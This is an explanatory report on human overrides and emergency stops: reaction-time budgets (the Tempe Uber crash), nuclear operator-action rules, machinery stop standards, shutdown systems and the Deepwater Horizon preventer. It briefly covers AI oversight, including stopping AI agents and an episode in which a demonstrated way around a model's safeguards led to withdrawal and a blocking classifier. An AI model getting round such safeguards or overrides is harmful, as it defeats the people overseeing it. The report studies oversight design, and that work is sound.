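# Human override of autonomous systems: designed in beforehand or added after an incident

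## What is a human override, and when can it be added?

A human override is an action a person takes to stop, pause, correct or replace what an automated system is doing. Examples include pressing the red button at the foot of an escalator, disconnecting an autopilot, and cutting off an AI model's access to a company's files. Lawmakers have long required the means to do this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an 1893 US statute that required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engine driver could control the train's speed.

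People create some overrides before a system first runs, improvise others during an emergency, and add others afterward. Whether the timing matters depends on what the override consists of, because the word covers several different things.

### Kinds of override

One operator might supervise a fleet of warehouse robots, which carry shelves to the people who pack orders, by watching camera feeds and a dashboard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a fleet like this as an example of supervision from outside. The operator might have to approve a move before a robot makes it, such as entering an aisle where people are working. She might also pause the robot briefly, correct its route or lower its speed and let it carry on, take over and drive it by remote control, or stop it completely. A kill switch is the broadest form of complete stop, a single command that ends all of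 a system's activity or that of a defined part, such as every robot on one floor.

A pause and a complete stop differ in what it takes to start again. A pause can end at a touch or when a timer runs out. For AI applications with high safety needs, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for a stop function that takes priority over every other function, stays active until someone resets it, and accepts a reset only on explicit confirmation. These conditions are based on an international standard for industrial robots. According to the trade magazine Control Design, factory machinery stays still even after the reset, until it gets a separate, deliberate command to restart.

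Approval differs from the other kinds in a more basic way, which engineers and lawyers describe as the difference between a "human in the loop" and a "human on the loop". Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. They call the first position a gate and the second a switch. Two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, illustrate this. On one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; on the next, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. An operator at her desk would hardly notice which rule applied, but if she is away, the robot waits at the mouth of the aisle under the first rule and drives in under the second.

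Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop can give better protection than someone in the loop who approves everything without checking. A person who clicks "approve" four hundred times a shift may be checking nothing. One machine can also combine both arrangements. In their example, a self-driving car needs confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting its thresholds beforehand. Baum and Laux also distinguish live supervision from the review of daily or weekly logs. To override an output, a person must be able to act before it takes effect. Reviewing logs may change how the robots drive later, but it cannot prevent a collision that has already happened.

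Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the whole vocabulary because saying that a person is in, on or beside a loop tells the reader very little about what that person controls. The complaint is fair even with Baum and Laux's tighter definitions, which specify where a person stands in the process but not whether anything happens when that person acts.

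### The five links

For an override to work, five things have to happen:

1. Someone or something notices the fault.
2. A person with authority decides to act.
3. That person gives a command.
4. The command reaches the part of the system that acts.
5. The system enters a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm.

Suppose dust has blinded a sensor on one of the warehouse robots, and the robot is carrying a loaded shelf towards a packer who has knelt with her back to it to pick up a dropped box. The operator may see the danger if a camera covering the area is on the operator's screen. A monitor may also catch it. A monitor is any person, program or model that watches a system's behaviour and raises an alert or orders a stop.

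Someone who notices the problem also needs the authority and the means to stop the robot. A temporary worker ten metres away sees everything, but his supervisor has told him never to touch the robots. The operator has the authority, but she must find the right robot among sixty on the dashboard. Her command crosses the wireless network to the fleet software, then goes to the controller that drives the wheels. If the software only deletes the robot's next job, the robot continues its current job down the aisle. If the command reaches the wheels, they stop, which is probably enough on a level floor. On a ramp, the robot also needs a brake that holds, and an abrupt halt may topple a tall load.

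The fifth link is easy to forget because many household machines are safe once they are off. But the crew of an aircraft in flight cannot make it safe by switching it off. Perez describes a similar difficulty in chemical plants, where the running process controls heat and pressure and a sudden halt can let them escape.

If any one of the five links breaks, the override fails. The closest published counterpart to this chain is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. It adds that a person can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness, and if a suitable action is available at that moment. Its intervention step covers the last three links here. Keeping them separate helps because a missing button, a lost signal and an unsafe standstill need different repairs.

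A death near Boston shows that an override can fail even when its hardware works. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, as Perez recounts, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, although anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two events with different bystanders cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they do suggest that an override depends heavily on the people around the machine.

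In another of Perez's cases, an invented one, an AI agent controls an overheating oven. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment service.) The only person in the kitchen is a child, who can see the smoke but can't give the command without an account on the system. Agents also make the fourth link harder to secure, because the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the company that runs the servers may each control only part of it, so a stop at one point can leave the activity running at another.

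Perez has tried to measure how often the chain completes when AI causes harm. Two language models coded some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, and found no stop at all in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, the missing link was mostly authority, the second link, in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. The percentage is a rough estimate, because language models did the coding and a collection of harms will tend to leave out overrides that worked early enough to prevent a reportable incident.

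### Three moments of adding an override

A designed-in override is one that engineers specify, build and test before the system goes into use. An improvised override is one that responders put together during an incident. A retrofitted override is a permanent one that the system's owner adds after an incident shows the need for it.

People sometimes say that a company added a control "during incident response", which can mean either that it improvised an override during the incident or that it retrofitted one afterwards. An improvised override has to fit inside the time budget, the interval between the start of a fault and serious harm, and usually nobody has tried it before. The builders of a retrofit may have weeks, and they can test it.

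An improvised response and a lasting fix both appeared in one episode in June 2026. The US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing national security and a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company could already cut off access, but it had no control narrow enough for the order and improvised with a broader one. It then trained a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block that way around the safeguards, and access returned in stages until the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July. The classifier was the lasting fix, although it is an automatic filter and not a control that a person operates. Anthropic disputed the order and argued that no one had shown any harm, so there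 is disagreement about whether an incident occurred.

The three kinds of override differ in when people built and tested them. You can't tell this from when an override is used, because people also use designed-in overrides during incidents. The rider who pressed the button at Davis station in July, for example, was responding to an emergency with a device that was already there.

The parts of an override can date from different times. Washington's transit authority had stop buttons on its escalators but at first didn't publicize them, because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The signs were a retrofit to a designed-in override, and they fixed the part that depends on people knowing about the buttons. Gaube and colleagues note that staff may follow a policy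 set beforehand or work out an intervention just in time, so even a ten-year-old button can depend on a judgement made on the spot.

### The argument for a reversible pause

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops because they can mean a costly interruption and an awkward restart. Instead, people let the process run or find unofficial workarounds. As a design principle, he proposes that systems also offer a short intervention that is easy to start and reverse and ends by itself, while the automation stays active in the background. He calls the quality of a system that offers such options in an organised way "intervenability".

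His main example is the brake assistant in a lorry. When a car joining the motorway cuts in close ahead, the assistant brakes against the driver's wishes. Some drivers therefore switch it off in such places, and occasionally they forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would resume and signal that it had done so. The idea predates 2026, since *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) used the lorry case to argue against controls that offer only on and off, and asked for simple ways to reverse an intervention.

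The newer work adds six levels of override, ordered by how much planning each demands of the user. At the lowest level, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of children has passed. At the next, she parks the car herself. The higher levels involve changing a threshold for the occasion, experimenting to see how the system reacts, setting a change for a future period, and managing several processes that affect one another. All six are temporary. Herrmann says that if drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, this is a sign the system itself needs a permanent change, which would be a retrofit in this report's terms.

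Herrmann acknowledges that his work is based on earlier literature and examples. He derived the six levels by analysis, drawing on a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did no empirical research of his own. He says nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface, only single features such as the party setting on a heating system. Laboratory tests are also difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations, which are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

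Herrmann's best example, the lorry driver, is also weak evidence that people are reluctant to press a stop button. The driver disables a protective function so that he can keep working, which engineers call a bypass, and the danger comes from his forgetting to undo it. That is a good argument for bypasses that expire. Herrmann cites no measurements of reluctance to press stop buttons, and in some workplaces the opposite happens. Ground Handling International's *Why pushing the emergency button should be the last resort*, a trade opinion piece, complains that workers at airport gates continually use the emergency button to stop equipment. The piece proves little, but the habit fits Herrmann's reasoning only if restarting takes those workers almost no time or effort.

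The premise that stopping a system completely is disruptive has better support, at least for AI. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, warns that shutting a model down is more likely than a targeted restriction to break the applications customers have built on it, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. More people may also be trusted with the decision if a mistake would do little harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that junior technical staff should be able to pause the training of an AI model without approval, but need approval from more senior staff the longer the pause lasts. This proposal is also untested.

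So no one has yet tested the central prediction that people who can pause a system with little disruption will act sooner, or more often when they should, than people who can only stop it. Automatic resumption also carries a risk. In the warehouse example, a timer could restart the robot while the packer is still on her knees, bringing back the danger the operator had averted. A full stop would hold until somebody had looked down the aisle and reset the robot.

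## How quickly must a person act for an override to help?

An override can prevent serious harm only if the whole human response fits inside the time budget:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to serious harm

The time available and the time needed to act are both measured from the start of the fault. The time needed lasts until the system reaches a safe state, so it includes the delay before a signal arrives and the time a machine takes to stop after its brakes grip.

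Some harm has no single moment and builds up steadily. In that case, every minute of delay costs the same:

loss = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose an operator needs one minute to notice an alarm, ninety seconds to work out what it means and thirty seconds to act, three minutes in all. If a tank will overflow in twenty minutes, she has seventeen to spare, enough to go and check the level herself. If a car is five seconds from a collision, her response takes thirty-six times as long as she has, and even doubling her speed would not help. If a program is losing $10,000 a minute, her response limits the loss to $30,000, and every minute she saves reduces it by $10,000. Even when losses build steadily, she must act before the money runs out. In 2012, a faulty program brought the trading firm Knight Capital close to running out of money.

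The tank is an easy case only if somebody notices the fault early. If its level gauge sticks and nobody notices until the eighteenth minute, the operator has two minutes left, and she needs two just to decide and act.

### The Tempe crash

Late detection left little of the available time to act in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

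The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path into the car's lane. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

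Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second whenever avoiding a crash would take very hard braking. During that second the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but she got no alert when it began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When the second ended, the car still could not avoid the woman in its path within its braking limit. For such cases, Uber's design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, and ruled out maximum braking just to reduce the impact.

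The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before the collision. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car at 39 mph.

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's design switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of the woman's path. Its equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car would have avoided her in seventeen variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal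 sensors, but in a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, using a dummy with a bicycle, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. It calculated that the operator could have stopped before reaching the woman by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. The car would then have needed another 2.1 seconds to stop.

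### How long drivers take to respond

Those figures leave little time for an ordinary reaction. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of people taking back control from an automated car. They measured the time from when the car asked for help, or the hazard appeared, to when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Researchers in this field also count the time budget from the same starting point, so any delay in the car's own detection is additional.

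The average take-over time across 520 results was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each result was the average for a group of drivers, so individual drivers varied more.

Take-over times vary partly because people take longer when they have more time. The slowest group had a sixty-second countdown and used about a third of it. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a warning by sound than to one that was only visual. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a separate meta-analysis of 42 papers, examines distractions in more detail and sorts them by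 whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind.

The urgent average of 2.25 seconds falls within the NTSB's range of two to four seconds but exceeds its 1.9-second limit for a full stop. An attentive operator in Tempe might therefore have made the crash less severe without preventing it. The comparison is rough because many of the drivers in the experiments were busy with other tasks, whereas Uber told its operators to keep their hands and a foot hovering over the controls. But it suggests that Volvo's automatic braking would have mattered more than its warning, because a driver who took 2.25 seconds to react to a warning given 2.5 seconds before impact would have had a quarter of a second left to brake.

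An average response time is also a poor basis for a safety design. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses, and that the reported averages leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where nobody is in danger. Quick responses can also be bad ones, and in several studies drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard. For these reasons Zhang and colleagues decline to say what time budget would be safe. Two earlier reviews they discuss did give figures. One classed anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other rated ten seconds as adequate.

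### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

A designer who relies on a person has to assume a reaction time, as Boeing did for the pilots of its 737 MAX. Nuclear engineers often assume a very long one. Before a plant gets a licence, they calculate whether it would withstand a list of possible accidents, assuming that operators do nothing during the first part of each. In a real accident operators may act sooner, but the plant must not depend on it.

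In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* that safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about thirty minutes without any operator action. This period starts when there is an indication that the plant needs protection, so time during which a fault develops unseen does not count. The figure is guidance for inspectors' judgement, and the document also covers which actions operators may perform sooner. ONR is revising the principles behind the guidance, and its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a consultation draft of the new edition.

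American practice uses a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, whose required times vary with the accident. Designers used the first version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), to decide whether an action could be left to operators or had to be automatic. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, describes its timing requirements as simple, with conservative margins. Under the next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), a safety analysis could take credit for an operator's action only if the action met set time requirements. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures, shown here for an action that takes a single manipulation, such as turning one switch.

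| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 6 | 26 |

Each further manipulation adds a minute. Rarer events are allowed more time, presumably because crews know them less well. The figures come from simulator measurements and use estimates at the 95 per cent level, so they are a better guide to slow responses than the averages in the driving research.

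Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean company that designs nuclear plants, argue that their country's practice of assuming thirty minutes for every event of this kind is too cautious for the more frequent events and makes the calculated consequences worse. They give the example of a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries cooling water out of the reactor circuit. Korean analysts assumed thirty minutes for this break, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had accepted operator action after ten minutes at the American plant on which the Korean design was based. Even the standard would have required only fourteen minutes at the American plant, given the event's classification. The thirty minutes are therefore a safety margin that regulators and designers choose, and their choices can differ for the same event.

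The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), includes methods for calculating the time each such action requires and for validating the result.

The NRC once considered making nuclear plants automate more of what operators did. *Item B-17* recounts that in 1982, NRC staff estimated the benefit using assumed probabilities that a protective function would fail when called on. They assumed 1 in 10,000 for automatic controls. For trained operators, they assumed 1 in 100 during the stressful early phase of an accident and 1 in 1,000 later. The staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change their score for the proposal by a factor of 10 or 100 in either direction. The NRC eventually closed the matter without new requirements, concluding that better training, emergency procedures and plant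 examinations had dealt with the concern.

### Should machines stop and people restart?

A common conclusion from cases like these is that machines should stop fast processes and people should decide when to restart them. The case for an automatic stop is strong when there is only a second or two to act. Strictly speaking, such a stop is not an override, because people control it only beforehand, as with the emergency braking in Baum and Laux's self-driving car. Nobody can improvise a stop in the last second before a collision, so it must be installed and switched on before the fault begins.

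Even a process that leaves people enough time to act may be safer with a machine in charge. The NRC estimated that nearly two-thirds of the safety benefit came from automating the later, slower actions, because operators did far more of the work in that phase. This was true even though the staff assumed that operators were ten times more reliable by then.

The main objection to automatic stops is that they sometimes happen when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a false trip. Uber's worry about this was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for a harmless object may be hit from behind. In the eighteen months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of those collisions. False trips also give people a reason to switch a safeguard off, as Herrmann's lorry drivers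 do with their brake assistants.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose p is the probability that the hazard is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If failing to stop for a real hazard would do 99 times as much harm as stopping for a false one, the machine should stop whenever the hazard is more than 1 per cent likely to be real. If both mistakes would do equal harm, it should stop only when the hazard is more likely real than not. A person in front of a moving car is usually much closer to the first case. A chemical plant that is dangerous to halt suddenly may be closer to the second.

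After the crash, Uber gradually removed the one-second delay and let the car brake even when it could only soften a collision. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from the company and from tests at no more than 25 mph, while the Tempe car had been allowed to drive at 45 mph.

Better detection is a more convincing answer because it can reduce both missed hazards and false trips. Uber changed its software to remember an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber and Volvo also solved the radar and braking conflicts, so the factory safeguards could stay on when testing resumed in December 2018. Since this took about nine months,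 switching them off looks more like a choice than a technical necessity. Fear of false alarms was also a poor reason to give the operator no warning during the delay. A needless chime is much less dangerous than needless hard braking, although an operator who hears too many may stop paying attention.

Leaving the restart to people makes sense when the system is safe while stopped, because they have time to find out what went wrong. Uber suspended its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, at lower speeds and with two people in each car.

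But a stop can create a new deadline. Suppose a false trip shuts down a pump that cools a tank, and the tank will overheat in four minutes. An operator who needs three minutes to respond can restart the pump with one minute to spare if she doesn't first have to find out why it stopped. If she does, the plant needs a standby pump that starts automatically.

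## How is a stop built into industrial machines and plants?

Over decades, factory engineers have worked out how a person should stop a machine and have written their answers into international standards. The main one for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets out what the stop must do, whatever kind of energy drives the machine. A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment.

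### The emergency stop

An emergency stop begins with a single human action, such as pressing a red button or pulling a cord. ISO requires it to be available at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode. But it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

IEC 60204-1 describes three ways of stopping, which it calls stop categories.

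| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control | On |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, because it cuts the power immediately and no motor or software has to do anything after that. But a heavy saw blade may spin for a minute without power, while in a category 1 stop the motor could brake it to a halt in a few seconds before the power is cut. Category 2 leaves the power on, which suits a routine pause, such as when a robot arm has to hold its position. The standards don't allow it for emergencies because a fault in the controls could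 set the motor moving again.

Even a category 0 stop may have to leave something switched on. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a machine works on it. If the stop also switched off the magnet, the metal could fly across the workshop.

ISO also says that a person should not have to consider what will happen next before pressing the button. The designer must already have considered this when choosing how sharply the machine slows and in what order its parts shut down. This shortens the time needed to decide, which may be most of the time a frightened person takes to respond. It does not reduce the cost of lost production, which Herrmann says is why people hesitate.

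ISO also forbids a reset to restart the machine, because the person resetting it may not know why someone else stopped it. Suppose a worker on a forty-metre packaging line presses one of its six emergency stop buttons and reaches in to clear a jam. A colleague at the far end sees the warning light, assumes that someone leaned on the button by accident, and resets it. If the reset also started the line, it could injure the worker. Requiring a separate start command gives the colleague a reason to walk down the line and look, but this is still weak protection. ISO warns against relying on an emergency stop to prevent an unexpected start, so the worker should have cut the power with a lockable switch before reaching in.

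On a long production line, different stop buttons may control different areas. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a seller's summary of the standard, these areas may overlap, but the person standing at a button must be able to tell which area it stops.

The emergency stop supplements guards and other safeguards and may not replace them. The first edition of the standard, ISO (1996), already described the stop as a backup for when other measures fail. The stop cannot replace a guard because a person may not be able to press it in time. If a hand catches on material 20 centimetres from a pair of rollers that are pulling the material in at one metre per second, it reaches the rollers in a fifth of a second, before anyone can notice and press a button. A fixed cover over the rollers works even if nobody is watching.

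### Autonomous machines under EU law

In the European Union, much of this is also law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires most machines to have an emergency stop, except those on which the stop would not reduce the risk. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

It also has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which would include the warehouse robots in the opening example. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and give orders from a distance. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. Under this rule, the operator in the opening example could no longer slow a robot down or correct its route. The limit is presumably there because someone with a partial view could make things worse.

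The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need her intervention, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off. This makes the arrangement fail-closed, meaning that the activity stops if the control governing it breaks. The supervisor's commands must work only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. This provision is odd because, read literally, it covers the stop command as well as the start command, so a supervisor who loses sight of the machine when her camera fails could not stop it, even though she has an especially good reason to.

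The damage from that wording should be limited, because the machine is not allowed to depend on the supervisor for its safety. Its own control system must carry out the safety functions, even while she is giving orders. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both. So the robot should detect the kneeling packer by itself, and the supervisor is the backup, just as the button is the backup for the roller cover.

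Machines whose behaviour changes through machine learning must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. In July 2026 the European Union amended the regulation to require the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the regulation's main application date. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and the date is still January 2027 according to a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document.

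### The separate shutdown system

On many machines, stopping the motors removes most of the danger. A refinery or chemical plant still holds hot, pressurised or poisonous material after its pumps stop, so its engineers usually build a shutdown system, called a safety instrumented system, separate from the system that runs the plant. Two standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants.

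In the tank from the previous section, a gauge normally measures the level, a computer compares it with a target, and a valve adjusts the flow into the tank. The shutdown system has its own gauge near the top, its own logic (a small computer or a set of relays) and its own valve on the inlet pipe. When the level passes a fixed limit, the logic closes its valve and keeps it closed until someone resets the system.

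The duplication is useful because a stuck gauge is a likely cause of a tank overfilling. If the shutdown system relied on the tank's ordinary gauge, the same fault would also prevent it from detecting the overfill.

The shutdown valve is usually fail-closed. Compressed air holds it open against a spring, and if the air, power or signal fails, the spring shuts it. Many faults therefore cause false trips, which are expensive but safe. Other faults are dangerous and stay hidden until the valve has to close. For example, a valve that has stood open for three years may have corroded in that position.

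IEC 61511 normally also calls for a manual control, such as a button, that operates the valves without going through the system's logic. An operator can then shut the plant down even if the logic has failed, but not if a valve is stuck, because the button and the automatic system use the same valves.

The standards grade each shutdown function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. For a function needed no more than once a year, the grades, called safety integrity levels, are as follows.

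| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The level applies to the whole function, from gauge to valve, so an excellent computer cannot make up for a poor valve. Engineers set the required level by how often the danger arises and how much harm it would do. If the tank would overfill once in ten years without a shutdown system, and the company accepts one overflow in a thousand years, the system may fail no more than once in every hundred times it is needed.

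### How likely is the stop to fail?

For a system with one channel, meaning a single chain of gauge, logic and valve, engineers use a simple approximation:

probability of failure on demand ≈ dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The test is a proof test, which exercises the function to reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden. The calculation divides by two because a fault is about equally likely to appear at any point between tests, so on average it has been there for half the interval when the demand comes.

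Suppose the channel suffers 2 dangerous hidden failures per million hours, or about one in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests:

0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088

With a test every five years:

0.000002 × 43,800 ÷ 2 = 0.044

The system would fail about once in 114 demands in the first case and once in 23 in the second. The equipment is identical, but testing it less often lowers it from level 2 to level 1, so the test schedule is part of the design.

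These figures assume that each test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of them, perhaps because the technicians never close the valve completely, and these faults stay hidden until an overhaul after twenty years. The faults that the test finds contribute 0.0079 and the missed ones contribute 0.0175, for a total of 0.025, nearly three times the original figure.

The shutdown system may also have help. If an alarm sounds when the tank is too full, an operator can close another valve by hand. Safety analysts commonly assume that she will fail one time in ten, provided she has enough time and a clear procedure. (The NRC staff's 1982 estimates for nuclear operators were much more generous.) With yearly tests, the chance that both protections fail would be:

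0.0088 × 0.1 = 0.00088

This multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown system share a gauge, and the gauge accounts for half of the system's dangerous failures. There are now two ways for the tank to overflow:

- The gauge fails (0.0044). The valve stays open, the alarm stays silent, and the operator has no reason to act.
- The logic or the shutdown valve fails (0.0044), the alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond (0.1). The chance of both is 0.00044.

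The total is about 0.0048, more than five times the original answer. The operator cuts the risk by less than half, whereas the multiplication gave a tenfold reduction. Better training would hardly help, because the risk would still be 0.0044 even if the operator never made a mistake. Adding a second gauge for the alarm would reduce the risk far more.

### Bypasses

A successful test of a shutdown system might shut down a running plant, so technicians often bypass the function while they work on it. If they do this for three days a year, the function is unavailable for 72 of 8,760 hours, which adds 0.0082 to the probability of failure. This nearly doubles the probability of failure for a system tested yearly, unless the plant arranges other protection during the bypass.

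IEC 61511 requires plants to control bypasses. In practice, someone with authority approves each bypass and sets a time limit. The control room displays the bypass, and operators watch the hazard by other means until someone confirms that the protection has been restored. The display and the time limit guard against people forgetting that a bypass is still in place, as Herrmann's lorry drivers do. No permit system can prevent every wrong decision. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started as intended.

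Technicians sometimes have to open a machine's guard to adjust a moving part. The European Union's regulation allows for this with a special operating mode, in which the dangerous parts move only while the technician holds a control, and only in conditions of reduced risk, such as low speed. The mode blocks all other operating modes, but the emergency stop still works. Engineers design this bypass in advance, so it is likely to be safer than one a technician improvises with tape.

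### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died and seventeen were injured, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The last means of stopping the flow was the blowout preventer, a 57-foot, 400-ton assembly of valves on the seabed. It included a blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well.

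Two identical control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each operate the ram. If each had a failure probability of 0.0088 and they failed independently, both would fail on roughly one demand in ten thousand. The real pods were far less reliable. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling*, a trade magazine's account of the board's findings, reports that faulty wiring had drained a battery in the blue pod, which disabled the pod. The yellow pod had a different wiring fault and a different battery failure. These happened to cancel each other out, so the pod could probably still operate the ram.

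The formula for failure on demand would not have predicted any of this, because it covers parts that wear out or break at random. A miswired pod is faulty from installation until someone finds the mistake. A second pod adds little protection if the same people wire and test both.

Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills* cites a board investigator who said that the well's owner and the rig's operator tested the preventer only as a whole. Tests of its individual safety systems would probably have revealed the bad wiring and the dead battery. A test of the whole preventer can succeed with one dead pod because the other pod can still operate the device. A backup can therefore hide the faults it exists to cover, unless people test each channel separately.

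Another remedy is to make the mistake impossible, for example with plugs that fit only one socket. The European Union's regulation requires such a design where a faulty connection could create a risk. The regulation would not have applied here even if the well had been in European waters, because it excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery on board.

The board concluded that the preventer failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled, so the wiring and the batteries are probably not why the well stayed open. ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon pipe buckling caused blowout preventer failure* reports that the offshore industry remained largely unaware of what caused the buckling. The command could probably reach the ram, but even with perfect wiring the ram could not have brought the well to a safe state. When the board published these findings in June 2014, it warned that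 such preventers still posed a risk on many rigs (Borenstein, 2014, *Board*).

### The Chernobyl shutdown button

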